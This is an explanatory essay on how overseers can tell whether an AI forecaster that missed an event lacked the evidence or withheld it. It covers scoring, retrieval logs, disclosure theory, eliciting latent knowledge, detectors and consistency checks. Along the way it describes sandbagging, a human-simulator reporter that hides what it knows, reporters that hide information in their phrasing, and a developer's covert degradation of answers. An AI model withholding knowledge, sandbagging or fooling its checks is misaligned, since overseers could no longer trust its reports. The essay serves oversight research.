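# Telling apart ignorance from withholding when an AI fails to predict an event

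## What a missed forecast leaves unexplained

People now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate the probability of future events, such as whether a bill will pass, where an interest rate will stand in June, or whether a company will pay its debts. When a model gives a low probability to an event that then occurs, the reason may be unclear, particularly if the model's files contained evidence that the event was coming. The model may never have received that evidence, or may have received it and failed to see what it implied. It may also have drawn the right conclusion and left it out of the answer. The people who oversee the system need to know which of these happened, because a better search tool would fix the first problem but not the last. AI safety researchers study a general form of this problem called eliciting latent knowledge,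 which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.

Here, a missed forecast means any forecast that gave a low probability to an event that then happened, whether or not the forecaster was at fault.

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to search a store of documents (account statements, emails, loan officers' notes) and estimate the chance that each borrower will miss a debt payment within 30 days. The system gives one borrower, a supplier, a 6% chance, and the supplier misses the payment. Someone then finds a note in the document store, written before the forecast, recording that the supplier had broken a condition of one of its loans. Loan agreements often include such conditions, such as a requirement that the borrower keep its debts below some multiple of its earnings. Breaking one is a warning sign, though it is different from missing a payment.

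### How a language model arrives at a probability

Some of the model's information comes from training, in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. That text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. The model may have learned from training that companies in breach of their loan conditions miss payments more often than others. It cannot have learned about the note that way, because the note is private and recent. The note can reach the model only through retrieval, in which software searches the document store and pastes what it finds into the prompt, the full text that the model receives. The model then usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and ends with a number. Most systems choose each word partly at random, so a second run on the same prompt might well end at 4% or 9%.

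Specialised forecasting systems have more stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves documents and filters them for relevance and recency. Several models then forecast, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast. The system can lose the note at any of these stages, even the last. In a simpler system that averaged five models' forecasts, if four models overlooked the note and each gave 3%, while one used it and gave 18%, the average would be 6%.

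The parity in that title is measured against forecasts that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, made in 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. A contest with people in the same season is a better guide, and Wilson (2026) reports one from the forecasting platform Metaculus in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap too small to show which side was better (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 20 points. Incompetence was the natural explanation for a miss when machines forecast so much worse than people, but it is a weaker default now that the gap has narrowed.

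### What the score can and cannot show

The usual measure of a forecaster is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. The 6% forecast would have scored 0.06², or 0.0036, if the supplier had paid. Because the supplier did not pay, the forecast scores 0.94², or about 0.88.

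The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for one the institute ran a year later. A single miss like the lender's, among a hundred questions, adds almost 0.009 to the average score, which is more than half of the improvement between those two models.

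Yet a good forecaster has to collect some of these penalties. A forecaster is calibrated when events to which it gives 6% happen about 6% of the time. If the lender has 500 borrowers at 6%, then about 30 of them should miss a payment, and if none did, the forecasts would have been far too high. The algebra makes the same point. Let *p* be the chance that the evidence really supports and *q* the chance that the system states. The expected Brier score is then

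(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and honest reporting does not lower it. At *p* = 6%, it is 0.056. The first term measures the error in the stated probability and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The formula does not depend on why the two differ, so a system that never saw the note gets the same score as one that deliberately ignored it, if both report the same *q*.

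Calibration helps even less. Suppose that 50 of the 500 borrowers have a note on file about a broken loan condition, and that a third of these miss a payment, against 3% of the other 450. About 30 borrowers, or 6%, would then miss a payment, so a system that ignored the notes and gave every borrower a 6% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would be about 0.056, compared with 0.048 for a system that used the notes. The lender would have to watch closely to notice the difference, and still wouldn't know whether a faulty search or withholding had caused it.

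### Five explanations of one number

The missed forecast may have been bad luck. In that case, the system found the note and weighed it properly, and 6% was a reasonable estimate, perhaps because the bank had already forgiven the breach and the supplier had cash in hand. A careful analyst with the same papers would reach a similar figure, and about 6% of borrowers in the same position would miss payments.

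The search may also have failed to retrieve the note. Perhaps the note was a scanned page with no searchable text, or it ranked eleventh in a search that returned ten documents. This would be the simplest kind of ignorance. If this is what happened, the note should be missing from the retrieval log, and the forecast should rise when somebody puts the note into the prompt.

Ignorance also covers a system that had the note but never drew the conclusion. The note might record the breach but not its consequence, that the bank may now freeze the overdraft the supplier uses to pay its debts. In that case, supplying the note again should change little, but spelling out the consequence should raise the forecast.

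A fourth possibility is unexpressed knowledge, which is information that is present inside the system but does not reach its answer, with no sign of a policy of hiding it. The average of five models above is an example, since one of the five had used the note. Another example would be a single model that detected the danger but, out of a habit from training, kept its estimate close to the usual rate for borrowers of that type. In these cases, a direct question about the supplier's finances should reveal the danger, regardless of who asks or what depends on the answer.

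A system that is withholding has the information but, under some conditions, systematically leaves it out of its report or contradicts it. Its forecasts should therefore vary with those conditions. For example, they might stay low whenever the report goes to the committee that can cancel the supplier's credit, and rise when the same question is labelled as an exercise. This pattern spans many forecasts, so one forecast is not enough to establish it.

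All five end in the same output, the figure 6%. The written reasoning may not differ either. If it mentions steady revenue and a clean payment history and passes over the note, that fits a failed search as well as it fits concealment. (If it does discuss the note, overseers can at least cross the failed search off the list.)

Suppose that before the missed payment, the overseers thought it nine times as likely that 6% was a fair reading of the evidence as that the forecast left out a one-in-three risk. A missed payment is about five and a half times as probable if the risk was one in three as if it was 6%, so the odds drop from 9 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. It is still more likely that the forecast was fair and the missed payment was bad luck. If the forecast did leave out a one-in-three risk, the reason could be ignorance, unexpressed knowledge or withholding. Each of these made the missed payment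 equally probable, because the real risk was one in three under all of them, so the miss doesn't change their relative odds. Overseers would need evidence other than the forecast and its outcome to tell them apart.

### Establishing what the system was exposed to

The easiest evidence to collect is a record of what reached the model. A useful retrieval log holds every search query, the documents that came back, their order, and their text at that moment, since people may edit the files later. The model may still not receive the supplier's note after a search retrieves it, because a filter may discard it or the software may cut a long document after a few pages. Overseers therefore need the exact prompt, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), and any notes that the system keeps for itself between sessions. If the supplier's note appears in none of these, the system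 did not have it, and the inquiry can turn to the search tool. If the note is in the prompt, overseers can rule out only a failed search, because the model may have received the note without using it.

Lenders without such records will have to reconstruct them, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to distrust the result. The paper examines backtesting, in which researchers ask a model about past events as though they were still in the future. Later information keeps getting into these tests because websites change without a change to their stated dates, and search engines rank old pages with current algorithms. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to dates before 2020, the search engine returned pages on American electoral politics, which the date became associated with only in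 2021. Another page, dated 14 January 2024, mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize that was announced that October.

If the lender's staff repeat the original search after the missed payment and the note comes up first, they have learned little about the original search. By then colleagues have opened the note, linked to it and quoted it, any of which may have raised its ranking. Hindsight bias also inclines the investigators to see the missed payment as more foreseeable than it was. Original information can also disappear from records. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001; many data repositories no longer carry the original figures. An investigator working from the revised figures could accuse a forecaster of ignoring numbers that nobody had yet published.

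The choice of question can leak the answer. Suppose that in 2025 an evaluator asks a model an old question, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could only be known in 2025 if she had already died. A model that can tell it is taking a backtest can therefore infer that the answer is "no" without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set revealed their answers by resolving early, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. This matters for the lender because an obvious next step is to ask the system the supplier question again. If the forecast now jumps from 6% to 60%, the system may have withheld information it had all along, or it may have been ignorant the first time and since inferred from the question, or from an updated file, that something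 went wrong.

The knowledge cutoff is not a firm date either. Developers publish it to warn users about stale answers, and data that they collect later, such as users' ratings of responses, can carry newer facts into the model. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and, when asked about a 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, answered that there was no public record of one. When Paleka and colleagues stated in the system prompt that the cutoff was November 2023, the model produced the date and city of the November meeting. One instruction may have suppressed the information and another released it, but the press had been discussing a visit by Xi in October, and Paleka and colleagues concede that the model could have guessed the day. They recommend allowing a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff or, better, using the model's release date,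 which is a strict upper limit unless someone updates the system prompt afterwards. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app, for a model with a cutoff of November 2024, reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump took office in January 2025.

### Withholding without intent

Even if the records are good and the note was in the prompt, a missed forecast is not enough to conclude that the system hid it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns against this kind of inference. The paper, written by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers thought she had combined the signs to make a new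 phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realizing it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign sentence was a string of repeated requests for an orange. The field had relied on anecdotes, without control conditions, and had never spelled out the more mundane hypothesis that the animals were signing more or less at random until they got a treat.

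Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on AI, including studies of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. In one study, researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers where right ones might be dangerous. In another, they told it that scoring above 50% in mathematics would prevent its deployment. The models did underperform, but both prompts supplied the reason for failing. The experiments therefore show that a model can sandbag, but they don't show how often one would do so unprompted. The lender has even weaker evidence, a single anecdote consisting of one note and one low forecast, which is explained just as well if the model read the note and missed the point.

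One reply is to define deception without reference to intent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call an output deceptive if it systematically causes or sustains false beliefs in people, and treat its cause as a separate, empirical question. In their example, a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for anxiety. The model might say this because it lacks accurate information, because it has mixed evidence but training rewarded agreeing with the user, or because the false belief serves an objective it is pursuing, such as keeping the user engaged. They count only the last case as strategic, and to establish it they ask for evidence that the model has the objective, that it internally represents misleading the user as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output on that basis.

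The definition of withholding above takes the same approach and doesn't rely on intuitive judgements about a model's motives. This answers only half the criticism. Saying that a model withholds "systematically" is a claim about many cases under contrasting conditions, so it requires the controls that Summerfield and colleagues found missing. Intent also keeps some practical importance. If the behaviour is a side effect of training, different training may fix it, but if a system misleads in pursuit of an objective, the objective itself needs limits.

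Researchers have also studied omissions less than false statements. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, related to deception. All of them tested for false statements, but only 18% tested for omissions, because testing for an omission requires someone to specify what the model should have said. In the lender's case, the note specifies this.

### When something other than the model withholds

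The language model is only one component of the lender's system, and the withholding may happen in another. This can be hard to see from outside, as a recent case shows. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, the long document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Simon Willison, a programmer, preserved a since-removed passage of the card in his blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). According to the passage, Anthropic had added safeguards against requests for help with building the most advanced language models, including help with training infrastructure. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The methods included changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal states in a chosen direction) and retraining a small set of the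 model's parameters. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a user could thus receive a deliberately weakened answer and take it for the model's best. An evaluator likewise could not tell from the answer whether a poor result on a task of this kind came from the model's own failure or from the safeguard.

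Anthropic reversed the policy within days. In its announcement, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, and that invisible ones had let it release the model quickly with few false alarms. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Under the revised policy in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in the company's apps goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified, while software that calls the model directly gets a refusal and a reason by default. The *System Card* also confirms that the first version altered the model's capabilities while it ran, and that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. An evaluator who met such a failure without an explanation would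 surely have attributed it to the model.

The testing company Vals AI could separate Fable 5's refusals from its wrong answers because each refusal left a trace. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI scored the model twice on a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when refused questions were passed on to Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. But Anthropic's coding tool recorded model switches in a separate log, so evaluators who looked only at the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

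Hidden limits would do the most damage where failure is already hard to interpret. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents running on Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions that human scientists had answered in papers not yet public. Those scientists graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The evaluators had the complete logs but still disagreed on whether the agents had lacked creativity, shown poor judgement or settled on an approach too early. If the agents had run on the first release of Fable 5, the evaluators would also have had to consider interference by the developer. The safeguard was narrow and might never have affected these tasks, but the evaluators could not have checked.

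The lender faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A software supplier may have instructed the model never to comment on named clients' solvency, or a privacy filter may strip loan officers' notes from everything the model writes. In either case the system as a whole withholds information, and studying the model's motives won't reveal why. The lender could find an instruction in the exact prompt and a filter in the software's configuration, if it has access to them. A steering vector that the developer applies on its own servers would appear in neither, so the lender would depend on the developer to disclose it.

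## What theory says about reading silence

Economists took up a version of the lender's problem around 1980. A seller who may know something about the goods keeps quiet, and the buyer has to decide what the silence means. The right interpretation depends on how likely it was that the seller had anything to report.

### Silence from a party known to be informed

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven could have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no promise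 is empty. A seller who understands this will state the exact number.

Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 disclose their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to disclose too. Once they do, the average among the silent drops to 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose as well, and so on down to the bottom.

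Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom stated that this relies on an extreme assumption, which is that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested making the amount of data uncertain, but left that case to others.

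Unravelling can also stop when disclosure has a cost, because parties with poor news stay silent to avoid it. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0.05, Smith's condition implies that everyone below 0.1 stays silent. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few items. The salesman reports the best few, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, a forecasting system told to give three reasons will leave out a fourth, and the lender shouldn't treat that omission as an empty box.

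### Silence from a party that may know nothing

A few years later, Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied the case where investors don't know whether a company's silent managers have no news or bad news. Managers with no news can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

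A simple version has an exact solution. Let *x* be a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, such as the financial soundness of the supplier. A party learns *x* with probability *p* (not the *p* in the Brier score formula) and otherwise learns nothing. The party wants the listener to believe that *x* is high. It may disclose *x* or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If it stays silent, the listener estimates *x* as the average among silent parties.

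An informed party gains by speaking only if *x* is higher than that estimate. It therefore speaks above some threshold *t*, and *t* must equal the listener's estimate after silence. Silence arises either because the party is uninformed, which has probability 1 − *p* and an average value of 1/2, or because it is informed and *x* is below *t*, which has probability *pt* and an average value of *t*/2. Averaging the two gives

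*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

Multiplying out leaves a quadratic equation, *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, whose positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

At *p* = 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and *t* is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. A quarter of all parties are silent because they know nothing, and another quarter (0.75 × 1/3) because they know that *x* is below 1/3. Half of all silences are therefore withholding. The listener's estimate of 1/3 is also consistent, since *x* averages 1/2 in the first group and 1/6 in the second, and the groups are the same size. The listener treats a silent party that knows *x* is 0.1 as though *x* were 0.33, because some silent parties know nothing.

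The share of silences that are withholding simplifies to 1 − √(1 − *p*), which rises quickly as *p* approaches 1.

| Chance that the party is informed (*p*) | Threshold (*t*) | Chance of silence | Share of silences that are withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Because *x* is uniform, *t* is also the chance that an informed party withholds. That chance falls from 49% to 9% down the table, while the share of silences that are withholding rises from 5% to 90%. So if a party is almost always informed, most of its silences can be withholding even though it rarely withholds. To interpret a particular silence, an overseer needs some idea of *p*, the chance that the system is informed, as well as how prone it is to withhold.

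### What exposure records add

Records of what reached the system let the lender replace the average *p* with a figure for the particular case. At *p* = 0.75, the lender starts with an even chance that a silence is withholding. If the log doesn't contain the note, *p* falls to 0. If it does, *p* rises, but not to 1, because the system may still have missed the relevant point.

Records can also change behaviour, if the party knows about them. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) finds that the threshold for withholding falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. In the uniform example, suppose the listener has an even chance of finding out whether a silent party was informed. A party caught withholding then gets only the average value among withholders, *t*/2. At *p* = 0.75, this lowers the threshold from 0.33 to about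 0.23. Among silences that remain unexplained, the share due to withholding falls from 50% to about 41%.

Later events can also expose withholding. Jung and Kwon point out that investors may learn bad news from another source, and that managers then disclose information showing things are less bad than feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. Similarly, after the missed payment, the system might produce a reassuring detail from an old file that it had never mentioned. But it might have found that detail only by searching the files again, so the lender would need the original log to tell whether the system had seen it before.

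### Where an AI system departs from the model

The derivation depends on the party wanting to be thought well of. A language model may have no stake in what the lender believes about a supplier. If it leaves things out for reasons unrelated to whether they are good or bad, the average value given silence is 1/2, and a lender who assumes the worst will be too pessimistic. The assumption is doubtful even for people. Smith notes that managers often volunteer bad news, which they may do to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. Training could give a model something that works like a stake, for example if users rated reassuring forecasts more highly, but it would take experiments to find out whether the model then tended to omit good news or bad.

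The assumption that sellers cannot lie also fails for language models. Grossman justifies it by supposing that buyers can check a seller's claims after the sale and hold the seller to a guarantee. A language model can state that the file contains no warning signs even when there are some, and a guarantee cannot deter a model that has no money to lose.

Other differences help the overseer. The lender can remove one document from the model's prompt and ask again as often as it likes, provided it has kept the exact prompt and the model hasn't changed. It can then measure how often the model omits the note under different conditions. Dye's investors couldn't rerun a manager's decision this way, so they had to infer his behavior from his incentives. The lender may also be able to examine the model's internal states, for instance with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece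 of information from those states.

### Omission without a motive

A system can leave information out systematically even if it gains nothing by it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how ordinary training could bring this about, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault's locks, sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some are too complicated for people to follow, and one might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there.

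The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict that video correctly, so in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a reporter, an added part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. People can train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for them to be confident of the answer.

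Two different reporters would do well in this training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates what the predictor represents into plain language. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. Wherever people can check, both give the same answers and get the same training score. If someone has tampered with the camera in a way that nobody could notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. When the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and so scores higher than the direct translator.

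The human simulator would be withholding under the definition used here, because the system has the information and its reports contradict that information when people can't see the truth for themselves. No incentive model would predict this, since nobody benefits. No audit that used only questions with known answers would detect it.

Forecasting is partly protected because the lender learns thirty days later whether the supplier paid, so training on outcomes rewards accurate probabilities over whatever a loan officer would have guessed. This protection doesn't extend to the system's explanations. If staff grade its explanation of why it gave 6% without having read the whole file, one that matches their impression will score as well as a true one.

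### Attempts at a solution

Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a failure if anyone can describe a plausible case, however improbable, in which it would produce the wrong reporter. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, ran a contest under this standard in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals and 32 prizes, along with a counterexample to each main family of ideas.

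Several entrants suggested rewarding the reporter for answers that differ between a world with a real diamond and one with a faked video, since the human simulator answers identically in both. A dishonest reporter could get this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers. Others wanted the answers to be useful to a second AI, but the reporter could then pass information through its phrasing or through made-up answers to questions that people can't check. Another idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world has barely changed. For example, if a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe" when the movement becomes too quick to see. But the predictor's internal states may also change abruptly. If it stores facts as sentences,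 adding "not" barely alters the sentence but reverses its meaning.

Another response is to give the human judges extra sensors that the model was never asked to predict. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center worried that the human simulator would learn to predict those readings too and so become a better simulator. He claimed only that such failures are possible.

Four years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their model of training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. Their example is an engineer who labels computer code as correct or incorrect and misses only very subtle bugs. If the engineer makes mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, every system that performs optimally will simulate the engineer. If the engineer makes no mistakes in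 training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the engineer. The theorem applies to any method that treats all equally capable systems alike, so no method based only on behaviour can guarantee honesty.

The result establishes only a possibility, so its practical importance depends on which reporter training tends to find. Neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first. If stating what the predictor represents is simpler than imitating human judgement, training could favour honesty without guaranteeing it. The counterexamples from the contest often assume instead that imitating a person is the easier computation. The proof does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such readings as training feedback.

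Their definition of honesty needs adjusting for forecasts. It classes an answer as honest if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. Suppose a system is asked whether the supplier will miss a payment. It can answer "no" and count as honest whether it internally assigns a chance of one in three or 6%. The natural extension to probabilities is to require that the stated number match the internal one.

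*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train models with flawed evaluators. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator that will grade the answer, including its flaws. In deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training, in the hope that the model will extrapolate. In one test, a small model judged users' answers to one-digit additions, and the training reward favoured agreeing with the user. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers with accurate descriptions, compared with 47.9% without descriptions and 47.6% with shuffled ones. However, three of the nine training runs failed. In a second test, on politically slanted writing, the method raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the same model's 82% before any slanted training.

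These results are encouraging for reducing flattery, but the arithmetic test has little to do with hidden knowledge. The researchers know the right answer to every sum, so they can check whether the method has worked. In the vault, the model would have to extrapolate to an evaluator that isn't fooled by tampered cameras, and no one could confirm that it had.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design that addresses both the stake and the human simulator. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers, so it has no direct reason to prefer one outcome to another. The training data also distinguish facts from claims. Most text enters as "this source asserted X", and X itself is a separate statement whose probability the predictor must estimate. A user can then ask for the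 probability of X itself instead of a prediction of what a person would say about it. The design is still largely theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that labels facts and claims must achieve, but they don't supply a finished algorithm. They acknowledge that the problem of latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because the network could hold beliefs that it can't express as statements.

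No proposal so far guarantees that a system will report what it knows, so overseers have to rely on detectors that are sometimes wrong. They need a way to decide how much to trust those detectors.

### How much a detector's flag is worth

Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. The calculation about the supplier's missed payment already used it in its odds form:

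odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. Suppose a detector flags 78% of missed forecasts where the system withheld information, and 20% of honest misses, meaning those due to bad luck, ignorance or unexpressed knowledge. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 78/20, or 3.9.

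If 1% of misses involve withholding, a flag raises the odds of withholding from 1:99 to 3.9:99, a probability of about 4%. Out of 10,000 misses, the detector flags 78 of the 100 that involve withholding and 1,980 of the 9,900 that don't. A lender that treated every flag as proof would be wrong about 96 times in 100. When a miss isn't flagged, the probability of withholding falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

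The same detector's flags would be correct about 80% of the time if half of all misses involved withholding, as half of all silences do in the disclosure model at *p* = 0.75. The lender can't judge how far to trust a flag from a published accuracy figure without an estimate of the base rate, the proportion of misses that involve withholding. Finance researchers have estimated how often company managers withhold news, but there is no particular reason to expect a language model to withhold at the same rate.

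Exposure records also help here. Suppose the logs show that the decisive evidence reached the system in only 1,000 of the 10,000 misses. All 100 cases of withholding must be among those 1,000, so the base rate in this group is 10%, and about 30% of flags are correct. The lender has made a flag almost eight times as likely to be correct just by not running the detector on the other 9,000 misses.

A second detector with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 3.9 again if the two detectors' errors were independent. Starting from 1%, two flags give a probability of about 13% and four give about 70%. But independence is a strong assumption. Two detectors that both respond to the presence of the note inside the model will both mistake unexpressed knowledge for withholding, so the second flag would add almost no evidence.

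## Comparing a system's forecasts with its other answers

An overseer can look for hidden information by asking the system several questions whose probabilities are logically related and checking whether the answers can all be right. This check doesn't require knowing the outcome or having access to the model's internals, so the lender could use it before the payment is due.

Suppose the system gives a 6% chance that the supplier will miss the payment and, in a separate chat, an 80% chance that it won't. If each probability is the price in dollars of a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, a trader can buy both contracts for 86 cents. Exactly one will pay, so the trader makes 14 cents whatever the supplier does. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. It shows that the two answers can't both be right, but not that the 6% is the wrong one. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive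 Models* (2026) makes the general point that a Dutch book concerns whether valuations are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

### The checks and the trader's profit

Most current work on forecasts of this kind goes back to *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had found in 2023 that GPT-4 failed simple checks such as the one above. The 2024 paper extended the idea to ten checks with a common unit of measurement. The main checks are below. F(A) is the probability the forecaster gives to A.

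| Check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(B), where B is A in other words |
| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B), where A implies B |
| And | F(A and B) is at most the smaller of F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 |
| Or | F(A or B) is at least the larger of F(A) and F(B), and at most F(A) + F(B) |
| And–or | F(A) + F(B) = F(A and B) + F(A or B) |
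| Conditional | F(A) × F(B if A) = F(A and B) |

The unit is the profit that a trader can guarantee by betting against the forecaster. At fixed prices, the trader could repeat the supplier bet forever, and any inconsistency would be worth an infinite amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices move as the trader buys. Moving the price of an event from *p* to *p*′ earns ln *p*′ − ln *p* if the event happens, and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit that the trader can be sure of. For negation it has an exact formula:

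V = −2 ln[√(F(A)(1 − F(not A))) + √((1 − F(A))F(not A))].

For answers of 6% and 80%, the square roots are about 0.110 and 0.867, and V is 0.047. The trader earns this by moving the two prices to 11% and 89%. A forecaster fails a check if V is 0.01 or more, about the score for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The same gap between the total and 100% gives a higher V when an answer is near certainty. Answers of 89% and 1% miss 100% by ten points, as 50% and 60% do, but they score 0.057.

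The researchers took some questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write others from news articles. All the questions were about events after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs. GPT-4o then wrote opposites, paraphrases and combinations of these questions. Random pairing would combine unrelated events, as in asking whether SpaceX will reach a certain value if Sri Lanka has a good rice harvest, so a model rated candidate pairs for relevance and the researchers kept the highest rated. Another model call removed sets that lacked the intended logical relation. The forecasters answered every question separately.

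OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on the platform questions, 41% of the conditional checks and 27% of the consequence checks.

More inconsistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores. For the conditional check, the correlation was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters with more negation errors were, if anything, more accurate. Averaged over all checks, it was 0.62 and 0.49. General ability explains part of this, since error rates on a standard knowledge exam also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

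Making forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the prices the trader would set, the model did better on the check in question, but not reliably on other checks or on the Brier score. Even a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

### Newer models on the same checks

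Some of these errors have become rare. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and three never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. The other two did so on 5% and 10% of items. But on questions where the probability should only rise or only fall as some quantity increases, all five put probabilities in the wrong order in 28% to 33% of cases.

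Training a model on forecasting improves its consistency unevenly. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), it cut the trader's profit against a small open model by 15% on Paleka and colleagues' questions, but results on the negation check got worse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists other training methods that reduce violations. But if developers train models to pass the checks, passing them will mean less.

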